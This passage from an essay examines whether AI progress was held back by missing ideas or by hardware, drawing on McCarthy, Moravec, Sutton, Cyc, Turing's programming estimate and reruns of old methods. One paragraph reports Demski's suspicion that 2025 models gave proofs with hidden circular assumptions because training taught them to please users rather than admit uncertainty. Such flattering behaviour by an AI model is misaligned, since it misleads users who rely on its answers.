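He also had a rule for telling when ideas are missing. If computers did worse than people at a task, or needed a lot of computation to do as well, he concluded that the programmers didn't understand the mechanisms the task requires. Under this rule, hardware can almost never be the answer. When a faster machine succeeded where a slower one had failed, McCarthy could always say that a better program would have succeeded on the slower one. He may have been right, but the faster machine's success is not evidence that he was.

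We can check McCarthy's diagnosis against chess. In the Lighthill review, he said he would lose a £250 bet if chess programs were still no better than experienced amateurs by 1978, and he lost it when the Scottish master David Levy beat the best program that year. He also expected that a program would probably need to use general patterns of pieces, as people do, to play like a master. But in 1983 Belle became the first machine to earn a master's rating in the United States, using special circuits that examined more than 100,000 positions a second. Faster search was enough to reach that level without the idea McCarthy thought was missing.

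In 2007, McCarthy called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness". He thought they lacked the mechanism people use to divide the board into local fights, study each one, and then consider how they affect each other. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining trained networks that suggested moves and judged positions with a search method that researchers had developed for Go about ten years earlier. New ideas did matter, as McCarthy expected, but nobody had to write a procedure for dividing up the board. AlphaGo also needed far more computing power than a researcher could have had in 1977.

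McCarthy had an explanation for why such ideas can be simple and still take so long to find. In the recorded clip about the AI textbook, he says that AI concerns things "on the surface of our minds" and that people are bad at observing their own mental processes. *Out of Their Minds*, a book of portraits of computer scientists, quotes him as saying that facts about our thinking are hard to formulate but apparent once somebody suggests them.

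His example, the path from Leibniz to Boole to predicate logic, supports part of this. Boole's logic joins whole statements, and predicate logic can also represent their internal structure, including "every" and "some", as in "every dog has some owner". Boole published his algebra of logic in 1847, and the German logician Gottlob Frege published a full predicate logic in 1879. Neither needed a laboratory or a computer, so a lack of computing power can't explain the delay.

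But McCarthy simplifies the history. The Stoics in ancient Greece had a logic of whole statements, with rules such as "if the first, then the second; but the first; therefore the second." Leibniz's manuscripts contain an algebra of concepts close to Boole's, but he left most of it unpublished, and scholars only brought much of it out around 1900. Some of those 150 years therefore passed because people didn't read, or didn't build on, what somebody had already found. The next step took only 32 years, from Boole's book to Frege's, and within about six more the American philosopher Charles Peirce and his student Oscar Mitchell had independently found a way to handle "every" and "some". When several able people work on the same problem, they may find a simple idea fairly quickly. McCarthy's example shows that clever people can miss simple ideas for a century, but only a handful of them were looking,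 so it is a poor guide to a field with a million person-years of work behind it.

It is also unclear whether formal logic was the right path. In a set of lecture slides, McCarthy says that Leibniz, Boole and Frege all wanted to formalise common sense, and that this needs methods beyond those that worked for mathematics. A proven conclusion in mathematics stays proven, but in daily life we might conclude that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, then take it back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. McCarthy spent years on logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn. Language models answer questions like the one about Tweety although their developers never gave them such a logic, so they did not need the next item on McCarthy's list.

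### Moravec's case for hardware

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was a student in McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford, had good reason to disagree with him about computer power. Moravec worked on a cart that used a camera to find its way around obstacles. It rolled about a metre, stopped for ten or fifteen minutes while the computer processed the pictures, then rolled again. In 1979 it crossed a room full of chairs in about five hours. The program worked, and with a faster computer running it, the cart would have crossed the room sooner.

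In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Moravec estimated that computers of the day were about a million times too weak to match an intelligent nervous system. He thought this gap was distorting research, because people worked on tricks for saving computation instead of on intelligence. He also noted that intelligence had evolved more than once, in animals as distantly related as octopuses and mammals. He took this as a sign that it might not be so hard to build once computers were powerful enough.

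His 1998 paper, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, has a more detailed calculation. It starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had programs that did roughly the same job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

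10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does about as much work for its size as the retina does, a computer needs about 10¹⁴ instructions per second to match the whole brain.

According to Moravec, the power available to a single AI program stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Computers improved during those years, but laboratories used much of the improvement to buy cheaper machines for more researchers, so individual programs ran no faster. By 1998, programs had several hundred times as much power. This is a direct answer to the slogan about fifty years, because for thirty of those years AI researchers had a hundred-millionth of the computing power that Moravec estimated they needed.

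Moravec's calculation is rough, as his own figures show. In 1976 he put the gap at a factor of a million, but by 1998 he put it at a hundred million for the same period. He also extrapolated from the retina, which researchers understood unusually well. They could count the instructions needed to detect an edge because they already had a program that did it, but nobody had a program for the parts of the brain used to understand jokes. Such a program might need far more or far fewer instructions than his extrapolation suggests.

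If McCarthy is right that the computers of 1977 were fast enough, some program must be able to do the brain's work with perhaps a hundred-millionth of the operations in Moravec's estimate. Such a reduction is possible for some tasks. A brain uses billions of cells to multiply two three-digit numbers, slowly and often wrongly, while a pocket calculator does it with a few thousand transistors. Nobody knows whether the computation needed for vision or conversation can be reduced nearly as much.

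Ordinary buyers can now get roughly the power Moravec called for. A gaming graphics processor from 2022 does nearly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second. Nobody has built an AGI with one, so hardware of that power was not sufficient by itself. Moravec could answer that a brain also has to learn, and that training a network means compressing years of learning into weeks. Byrnes thinks the same sort of processor would be enough to train a human-level AI, and that the method for doing so is missing. They roughly agree on how much computing a mind requires, but disagree about whether a lack of computing power was the main obstacle.

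### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, gave Moravec's argument its best-known later form in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He writes that over seventy years "general methods that leverage computation" had worked best. Researchers repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a subject into programs, which was satisfying and helped at first. Then computers got cheaper, and somebody using a general method with far more computation overtook them.

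Sutton draws this lesson from chess, Go, speech and vision. Speech recognition programs of the 1970s included knowledge about words, sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation did better. In vision, networks that learned their own features from pictures replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features. Sutton thinks two kinds of method, search and learning, keep improving as computation grows. The lesson is bitter because researchers often devoted their careers to knowledge that later turned out not to matter.

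A general method may do worse than a handmade one on a slow computer, so a sensible researcher in 1985 who compared the two would have chosen the handmade one. The right ideas can therefore look like failures for years, as back propagation did. This explains the lost decades better than hardware alone.

The AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, points out that Sutton's argument doesn't justify concluding, as some people do, that computing power is what matters in AI and clever algorithms are not. Sutton compares general methods with handmade knowledge, but somebody still has to invent the general methods. Learning and search were ideas, and so were the particular networks that made use of modern chips. Sutton also thinks ideas are still missing. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said language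 models were the wrong approach because they learn by imitating what people wrote instead of from the results of their own actions.

### Artificial Addition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition* (2007) is set in a world where people can add but don't know how they do it. The ability evolved, and it feels as immediate to them as seeing. Engineers build calculators by paying experts to type in facts such as "seven plus six is thirteen." The machines work for numbers up to a hundred but report an error for two hundred plus two hundred.

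In Yudkowsky's parable, people disagree about why machines add so badly. Some want to enter more addition facts. Others say nobody could ever type in enough of them, so the machine should learn from examples, as children learn by looking at groups of apples, or should read the facts on the internet. Some hope to imitate the brain or wait for faster computers, and philosophers argue that a machine can only simulate addition. None of them knows the method we learn at school, which is to add the digits in each column, starting from the right, and carry. Anyone who knows it can write a program of a few lines that adds numbers of any size. Yudkowsky concludes that if you keep patching an endless series of cases, you have not understood what generates them, and no clever plan can replace that understanding.

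The parable supports the slogan, since typing in sums is just labour and never produces a general adder. It goes further than the slogan in mocking people who expect learning and computing power to replace understanding. The later history of AI seems to refute it on this point. Developers trained networks on enormous numbers of examples without knowing how people understand language, and the networks learned to hold conversations, write programs and help prove theorems.

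Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested this on addition in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, where the count starts again after 112, and gave it about 30% of the possible sums. At first it memorised those and failed on the others, like the calculators in the parable. After much more training, it got nearly all the sums right, including the ones it had never seen. The researchers took the network apart and found that it was turning numbers into angles and adding the angles with trigonometry. Nobody had given it this method, and the researchers only understood it afterwards. So a machine can find a rule that generates the examples, even if its makers don't know the rule.

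Defenders of the parable have two replies. The first is that the makers did understand how to build and train a network that can find such rules. That was a major idea, and without it the same examples would have produced only a lookup table. The second is that a rule that fits the examples may not be the general one. The clock network has no answer for numbers above 112. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3, an early large language model, got all its two-digit additions right, but only about 80% of those with three digits and 9% of those with five. A child who has learned to carry doesn't lose accuracy this sharply as the numbers get longer. Later models do much better, partly because they write out the steps or use a calculator, and both rely on the method people already had.

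The evidence favours the first reply over the second. If the parable means that engineers must understand an ability before they can build it, trained networks refute it. Evolution was already a counterexample, since it involves no understanding and yet produced creatures that can add. If the parable means that labour can't replace insight into how to get an ability, it still holds, but the insight can be about learning in general instead of about addition, jokes or chess. One such insight could replace thousands of handmade programs. The philosophical theory of creativity that Deutsch demands also looks less necessary, unless it turns out that no known kind of training can produce creativity.

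### One idea or a series

Benson-Tilsen thinks people will first make AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence. His examples include gradient descent (adjusting a network's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors), search, probability distributions and universal computation. Many of these ideas depend on earlier ones, so adding more researchers can't speed up progress much. He treats whether we already have enough ideas as a separate question, and weakly believes that we don't. In 2023 he roughly guessed a 3–10% chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years and an even chance by about 2075.

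He suggests modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for several random events to happen one after another. If AGI needs k ideas in sequence, and each arrives at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that it is still missing after t years is

P(T > t) = e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

If Deutsch's single idea takes fifty years to find on average, then k = 1, λ = 1/50, and the chance of failing for fifty years is 37%. If there are instead five ideas to find one after another, each taking ten years on average, the average total is still fifty years, and the chance of failing for that long is 44%. So fifty years of failure hardly help us tell whether one idea is missing or five.

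If a single idea is missing, the chance of finding it in the next ten years is 18%, however long people have already waited. If AGI needs five ideas, the chance of having them all by then is 63% if people already have four, and below half a percent if they have none. People who argue about whether language models have most of what AGI needs are in effect arguing over which of these numbers to use.

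Benson-Tilsen has heard many people say that nothing obvious stands in the way any more. He answers that failing to see why a bridge would fall doesn't make it stay up. Others say that with so many people trying, somebody will find whatever is missing. Benson-Tilsen thinks that may be true, but he calls it an accounting mistake to conclude that nothing is missing, because the argument relies on somebody finding the missing piece. The slogan about fifty years can lead people to make the reverse mistake of concluding that nobody is close to the idea because nobody has found it.

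*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from 2025 between Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, discussed language models. Benson-Tilsen argued that evolution found its ideas through a long search over many designs of mind, with rich feedback on how well each one worked, whereas researchers have only a few ideas, which aren't very impressive. He also argued that children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it, while language models take concepts from human text. He therefore didn't think the models' performance was strong evidence that they had the makings of a powerful mind, especially since they did badly on really new problems and needed far more data than people.

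Demski, another AI safety researcher, first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. He dropped this argument when Benson-Tilsen pointed out that the models learn from human writing, which could well keep them near the level of the writers. But Demski thought developers had already found ways around this limit twice in a few years. A model that only predicts text can be at best as good as what people have written in quantity. For ChatGPT, released in 2022, OpenAI also used people's judgements of which answers were better, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. In 2024, developers went further by having reasoning models practise on problems whose answers a computer could check, so that neither human writing nor human judgement set the limit.

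On data, Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a person encounters growing up. They reached roughly the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, by changing the design somewhat and training on the same text repeatedly. That is far below current models, but it suggests that models need so much data partly because of how developers train them.

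Demski granted that the models of 2025 were poor at applying mathematics in unfamiliar ways. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he usually got one with a hidden assumption that the theorem was true, and newer models only made the mistake harder to spot. He suspected that training had taught them to please the user rather than admit uncertainty. By the end of 2026, computer-checked AI proofs of long-open problems had greatly weakened this example. Benson-Tilsen can reply that when a machine does something impressive, we should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than we had thought. That was a fair conclusion about chess, but anyone who draws it after every success will never see evidence that the missing ideas have been found.

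A listener at an earlier live debate between them had compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole, because he could name a fix for every flaw Benson-Tilsen named, but there would always be another flaw nobody had thought of. Demski replied that developers don't need a complete theory of intelligence in advance, because they can try again after each failure. He added that models might become good enough at AI research to fix the flaws themselves. If that happens, the ideas might still have to come one after another, but the wait for each would no longer depend on how many people are looking for it.

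## Writing intelligence by hand: Turing's estimate and the Cyc project

The guess of three thousand person-years that Rodney Brooks attributed to Alan Turing comes from a calculation in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper introduces the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a machine would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He called the problem of meeting this standard, which is much lower than AGI, "mainly one of programming."

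He did not expect hardware to be the obstacle. Machine parts comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells, so the machines probably needed no more speed. He would have been surprised if the game took more than 10⁹ binary digits (zeros and ones) of memory, half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. Somebody then had to fill that memory with a program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people working for fifty years would produce

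60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits.

Sixty people working for fifty years is 3,000 person-years. With weekends and holidays off, they would write about three-quarters of a billion digits, a shortfall that hardly matters in such a rough estimate. Turing's caveat that the work could be done in that time only "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket" is more important. He divided the length of a program by a writing speed, as one might for a payroll system, and allowed no time for working out what to write.

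### Turing's child program

Turing wanted a faster method and proposed one. An adult mind is the result of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Programmers could write a program like a child's mind and teach it, instead of writing the adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the program would be short. Teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

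Turing didn't expect anyone to get the child program right on the first try. The experimenter would write one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, but thought it would be quicker, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a cure. This is a search for a design, so when Turing called the problem mainly one of programming, he was counting the work of discovering what to write as programming. The slogan about fifty years is a weak objection to that broader claim.

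Turing also saw that rewards and punishments alone would be a poor way to teach, because each one conveys so little information. A child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The teacher therefore needed another way to communicate, such as a symbolic language for giving orders. Turing had built one small child machine and taught it a few things, but his teaching method was so unorthodox that he didn't count the experiment as a real success.

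Turing left open how much the child machine should know at the start. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logic built in, with definitions and propositions filling most of its memory. If the machine held "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true", it could combine them and start its homework. Thirty-four years later, the Cyc group in Texas began to build a machine much like this one, writing the propositions by hand.

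### Why Lenat chose to type it in

The computer scientist Doug Lenat had become known for programs that made discoveries. AM, his 1976 doctoral project, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It found prime numbers, among other concepts, but eventually stopped producing anything worthwhile. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb, but it stalled too. Lenat came to think that a program needs a large stock of everyday knowledge before it can keep learning by itself.

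In 1984 Lenat started Cyc at MCC, an industry research consortium in Austin. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) explained the plan in *CYC* by describing the limits of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying if-then rules. These programs could do impressive work in a narrow field, but they failed on anything their builders hadn't foreseen, and each new one took a lot of work to build. People cope with surprises by falling back on more general knowledge, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once, or by drawing an analogy with a distant subject. A doctor might think of an infection as an invasion and try to contain it. Cyc was meant to give programs the knowledge to do both.

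The obvious alternative was to let the machine learn all this from text. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explained why his group had put that off. In "the police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. A machine would therefore need common sense to read, but would have to get that common sense by reading. Lenat wanted to write about a million pieces of knowledge by hand, after which the machine could read and learn for itself. He recalled that he and Mary Shepherd began with little hope of success but saw no alternative.

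The 1985 plan states the code-only hypothesis almost word for word. It assumes that AI researchers had for many years understood enough about representing knowledge and drawing inferences, but "no one has sat down and done it." Lenat and colleagues called this humble and brash, and acknowledged that they might fail in some respects. They promised less than AGI, mainly a foundation on which others could build better programs. But Lenat's longer-term plan was for a machine that would read everything people had written and then run its own experiments. This makes Cyc the largest deliberate test of whether people could write general intelligence by hand.

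### From an encyclopedia entry to an inference

Lenat and colleagues began with a short encyclopedia article that describes coke as a hard, grey, porous fuel, high in carbon, that remains after coal is heated without air. They first entered these facts in a frame, a kind of form with labelled slots for colour, ingredients and so on. They then moved each fact to the most general concept it applied to, so that nobody would have to enter it again for the next fuel. Finally, they added everything the article's author had assumed readers knew, such as that half a lump of coke is still coke, that a heating process has a start and an end, and that people run an industrial process because its products are worth more than its inputs.

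The knowledge that readers use to connect sentences also had to be written down. From "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened," a reader gathers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. To draw the same conclusions, a machine needs the facts that people react only to events they are aware of, that they must be alive to be aware of anything, and that news about famous people spreads, especially to their rivals. A reader wouldn't expect Wellington to have heard about the death of Napoleon's barber.

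Even simple sentences were hard to encode. "Grebes have small wings" could mean that the wings are short in centimetres, short for a water bird, or short compared with other parts of a grebe. The team counted six possible meanings and made a separate kind of slot for each.

By 1995 the frames had given way to a form of predicate logic, in which an assertion looks roughly like this:

`(implies (isa ?X Human) (mortal ?X))`

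It means that if anything is a human, it is mortal. Lenat also gives examples in plain English, such as that people have to be awake to eat and that nobody can remember events that haven't happened yet. The Cyc team wrote general rules wherever they could, unlike the engineers in Yudkowsky's parable, who typed in sums one at a time. Cyc had about a thousand occupations. Recording that surgeons are rarely masons, that doctors are rarely plumbers, and so on for every ordered pair would take 1,000 × 999 assertions, or nearly a million. A single assertion covers them all: two occupations are probably unrelated unless one is a special case of the other.

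The inference engine is the part of the program that combines assertions to reach conclusions. Lenat and colleagues illustrate it with a medical program's rule that a patient has a symptom if they say yes when the doctor asks about it. The rule fails when a patient lies or forgets. In an ordinary expert system, somebody would have to notice each wrong diagnosis and add the exception by hand.

In Cyc, the person entering the rule marks the doctor's question as a kind of querying. The system already classes querying as a kind of two-way communication in which the person answering has to remember something. Communication has two conditions, that the listener understands and that the speaker wants to get the message across, and remembering has one, that the memory is accurate. The engine finds no list of ways a medical interview can fail, so it uses a general method, collecting the conditions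 on every step and negating them. This produces six exceptions, none of which anyone had entered for medical interviews. For example, the patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer, or not wanted to tell the truth.

This is real inference from general knowledge, and it became slow as the knowledge grew. With a million assertions, an engine has a huge number of possible next steps, and nearly all of them are useless. The team gave up on finding every valid conclusion in order to keep an expressive language and reasonable speed. They also added fast engines for particular kinds of problem, eventually more than 1,100. The most general engine was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it, and in 2010 they switched it off permanently.

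### From 150 person-years to 2,000

Lenat and colleagues planned to encode about 400 very different encyclopedia articles themselves. Between 1988 and 1993, a staff of ten to fifty would then copy and adapt these to cover the remaining 30,000 or so. They estimated that, at one paragraph per person per day, the work would take about 150 person-years in total, a twentieth of Turing's figure.

They also made a testable prediction. In 1985, each new article required dozens of new common-sense concepts. They guessed that after a few thousand articles the number would fall to about one for every ten articles, because the machine would already have nearly all the concepts it needed. If the number didn't fall, they wrote, that would be an interesting finding about common sense.

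The estimates rose instead. The project's 1990 midterm report gave a figure of two person-centuries, and by then the team cared more about what encyclopedias leave out than about what they contain. Sometime before 1997, the interviewer in WIRED's *CYC-O* reminded Lenat that he had once thought a million rules would be enough, then two million, then four million. Lenat replied that his team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are" and that another 20 to 40 million things had to be added over the next decade.

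Lenat reported in 1995 that a person-century of work had produced about a million assertions about 100,000 concepts. He thought the project was approaching the point where reading and learning could take over. In 2016, when Cyc was 31 years old, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described it as going into commercial use. At the Cleveland Clinic, for example, doctors could type a request for patients who had developed an infection after a certain heart operation, and the system was meant to find them and give its reasons. The developers had to add medical knowledge and a new interface for this.

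Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025), a self-described obituary, reports that the project accumulated 30 million rules over forty years, using $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Liu finds no evidence that it achieved general intelligence.

| Year | What the figure covers | Person-years | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Plan for a one-volume encyclopedia | 150 | not given |
| 1990 | Midterm description of the project | 200 | not given |
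| 1995 | Work done so far | 100 | 1 million |
| 2025 | Work done over forty years | 2,000 | 30 million |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing, because much of the later work went into applications for paying customers. But 2,000 person-years is two-thirds of Turing's estimate, and Cyc probably exceeded his limit on size. Picking one concept out of 100,000 takes about 17 binary digits, so an assertion that links three concepts takes about 50. Thirty million assertions come to 1.5 billion binary digits, which is 50% more than Turing thought the imitation game would need, but Cyc could not play it.

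The rate of entry is more informative than the total. If knowledge makes it easier to add knowledge, as Lenat argued, output per person should have risen sharply. It was 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995. After that, the figures in the table imply 29 million assertions in 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year. The cost of an assertion fell about sevenfold after 2015, but by then Cyc's staff were mostly entering rules for particular businesses, which are easier to formalise because somebody has usually written them down already. Neither change suggests that Cyc had started to teach itself. The comparison is rough, because Lenat also warned that the number of assertions is a poor measure of how much a system knows.

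### What a defender of Cyc can say

One defence of writing knowledge by hand is that the plan was good but logic was the wrong language for it. Stephen Wolfram has spent decades building software that computes answers from curated data. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he agrees wholeheartedly with Lenat that an AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world, but treats how to encode it as a separate question. He describes Lenat's approach as a classic one whose basic concept Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised.

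Cyc's history supports this defence. The original frames couldn't easily express that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, or that one country believes another wants something. At first each assertion carried a number for how certain it was, but this became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team replaced the numbers with arguments for and against a conclusion. They also had to sort assertions into contexts, since people can usually see each other's noses but not in total darkness. These were technical lessons, as Lenat presents them, but they also contradicted his 1985 assumption that AI already knew enough about representation. Anyone who says the formalism was wrong is saying that an idea was missing, so they can keep the hope of writing intelligence by hand but must give up the code-only hypothesis.

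Another defence, which has some force, is that 30 million assertions were too few. A company with 10,000 programmers does 2,000 person-years of work in about ten weeks. Lenat once suggested that a typical person knows about 100 million things. At 15,000 assertions per person-year and $100,000 per person, the missing 70 million would cost under half a billion dollars, which is little compared with what companies now spend on AI. But the target moved from one million to four million to tens of millions as the team approached it. Nobody can say what total would count as a fair trial, and Lenat's theory allowed for a threshold below which Cyc might show very little. Cyc is therefore strong evidence that 150 or even 2,000 person-years of hand-coding isn't enough, but weak evidence against the enormous job that already made up most of what was left of the code-only hypothesis.

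Defenders can also object that outsiders never got to examine Cyc properly. It never took part in public benchmarks, and Liu says the secrecy and insularity of Cycorp, the firm that took over the project in the 1990s, made matters worse. So we know less about what Cyc could do than the money spent on it would suggest. But if Cyc had begun to read and learn by itself, Cycorp would have had every reason to show it, and had decades to do so. The applications that people have described in detail look like good expert systems and database tools.

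A stronger objection to Cyc than its cost is that Lenat was wrong to think somebody had to put knowledge about the world into a program before it could read. Reading does take such knowledge, as he said, but he also wrote that statistics about which words occur together could not resolve ambiguous sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators. Language models now resolve them routinely, after learning from text without any hand-written common sense. His mistake was reasonable in 1984, when nobody had a program that learned in this way, or the text and computers to train one.

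### Two hundred lines

The programs that produce language models can be very short when stripped down. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI, has been writing such programs for over a decade. Henry, in *Microgpt.dev*, recalls learning how neural networks work from Karpathy's 2015 program, which had about 112 lines and generated text one character at a time. It used a standard library for the arithmetic and an older kind of network. In February 2026, Karpathy published a program that trains and runs a GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, in 200 lines of Python with no added libraries. According to *The Illustrated MicroGPT*, an earlier version had 243 lines before he simplified it.

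Karpathy says in *microgpt* that the file contains the whole algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency." The program reads a list of names and turns each letter into a number. A small network gives a probability to every possible next letter. The program compares these probabilities with the letter that actually comes next and uses backpropagation to adjust the network's internal numbers. It then repeats this with the next name.

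The network has 4,192 internal numbers, and training takes about a minute on a laptop. The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct letter. With 26 letters and a marker for the end of a name, guessing at random gives an error of ln 27 ≈ 3.3. After training, the average error is about 2.37, equivalent to guessing at random among about eleven options instead of 27 (e^2.37 ≈ 10.7). The trained network can also generate plausible new names.

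It can't do much else. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion internal numbers, about forty million times as many. Calling the rest "just efficiency" also leaves out a lot, because companies write large amounts of code to spread training over thousands of processors and to reward their models for good answers afterwards. The 200 lines therefore contain the central method, not a whole product. Still, the method is so short that if the file has around 10,000 characters, someone typing a thousand characters a day could copy it in ten days.

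GPT-3's learned numbers, by contrast, take up 2.8 trillion binary digits when stored at 16 digits each, which is 2,800 times Turing's limit. At a thousand digits a day, writing them by hand would take nearly eight million person-years. Much smaller models have since matched GPT-3, so many of those digits were unnecessary, but no plausible saving would make the job feasible for a team of typists, and nobody would know which digits to type.

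This makes it hard to say how much code a language model contains. The learned numbers determine what the machine does, as instructions would, so one could call them a program far longer than any that people have written. But no programmer wrote them, and a programmer who reads them can't tell what most of them do. If only the 200 lines count as code, nearly everything the model can do comes from something other than code. People who use the slogan about fifty years can take this as support, because writing the instructions was a small part of the work. Their opponents can answer that the design, once somebody had it, was just a short program.

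The file's length is also a poor guide to how hard it was to find. It combines inventions that researchers made over decades, including backpropagation and the design of the network. Karpathy had all of these available, and he still describes the script as the product of a decade-long obsession with simplifying.

Of the early proposals, Turing's child comes closest to this arrangement. The 200 lines correspond to the little mechanism, and the network's untrained numbers to the blank sheets. Turing even expected that the teacher would often have very little idea of what was going on inside the pupil. Training on text also avoids the trouble with "Casabianca." Telling the program whether a guess was right conveys at most one bit, but showing it the correct letter out of 27 conveys up to log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, and this happens for every letter it reads.

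Turing's estimate of the machine's education was much further off. He assumed it would take about as much work as teaching a human child, but a large language model is trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of years. A programmer in 1976 could have written the equivalent of Karpathy's 200 lines in a couple of weeks, but would have had no digital collection of text that large and only a very slow computer to process it.

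## Running new methods on old computers

People have run new methods on old computers, or on modern ones slowed to the same speed, and compared the results with what programmers got from such machines at the time. Since the hardware is the same, any difference must come from better methods or better data. The reverse test runs an old method on a new machine to measure how much speed alone improves the results.

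These tests can help show whether people were held back by a lack of ideas or by their hardware, which we can't tell from fifty years of failure alone. If a new method works nearly as well on the old machine as on a modern one, people back then lacked the idea. If it hardly runs, the idea wouldn't have helped them much.

### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. The trained network misread 102 of 2,007 new digits, or about 5%.

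Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022. The original pictures seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size, and his copy made 82 mistakes. He trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than on the original Sun workstation. He then added methods that researchers had developed since 1989, one after another, and separately tried a larger set of pictures.

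| Version | Mistakes out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 82 |
| + an error measure suited to choosing among ten digits | 87 |
| + a training rule that sets a step size for each weight | 72 |
| + extra examples made by shifting pictures one dot | 43 |
| + randomly silencing neurons in training, and a simpler neuron function | 32 |
| 1989 methods with 50,000 pictures | 54 |
| Later methods with 50,000 pictures | 24 |

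The later methods removed about 60% of the mistakes without any new data. They needed almost four times as much training, so the Sun workstation would have taken nearly twelve days instead of three, but LeCun's group could have waited that long. For this task, they lacked ideas and, to a lesser extent, pictures. The faster laptop didn't improve accuracy by itself, since training the same network more quickly doesn't change the mistakes it makes.

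But after these changes Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He thought much better results would take a larger network, and that in 1989 he could not have gone much further without a bigger computer. Several of the most important inventions since then, such as connections that let signals skip layers, matter only in networks far larger than this one. The experiment therefore shows how much hindsight helps on a small problem that the 1989 network had already mostly solved.

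LeCun's group also had to build its own tools. In an interview quoted in Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*, LeCun recalled that anyone who wanted backpropagation had to write it in Fortran or C. The group used SN, a program that did roughly what free software libraries do now. So ordinary programming work caused some of the delay in neural networks, though much less than it would have if the code-only hypothesis were true.

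### Chess at the speed of a 1994 desktop

Chess suits these experiments because the Elo system rates humans and machines on the same scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it used a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested whether all that hardware was necessary. The study limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a strong 2016 program without neural networks, could examine. To play at Kasparov's rating of about 2850, the program needed only the speed of a 486 processor that went on sale in 1994. With that program, an ordinary desktop of the time could have played the world champion on equal terms.

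A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), replaced general figures for processor speed with measurements of Stockfish on old machines. It also built a ladder of ratings by repeatedly playing Stockfish against a copy of itself with half the thinking time. The last column below gives the ratings from that ladder at 22.5 seconds a move, the pace used for its starting point.

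| Processor | Year | Positions per second | Stockfish 8's approximate rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386, 33 MHz | 1989 | 1,000 | 2550 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1995 | 6,200 | 2980 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 1999 | 127,000 | 3250 |

By these numbers, Stockfish would have passed Kasparov on computers from the early 1990s. The follow-up says 1997, which looks late, because a typical machine of that year would have needed only a few seconds a move. But it also warns that its match between speeds and years could be off by a factor of a few. The highest machine rating actually passed the highest human one in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. So better methods were worth about ten years of hardware progress, perhaps somewhat more.

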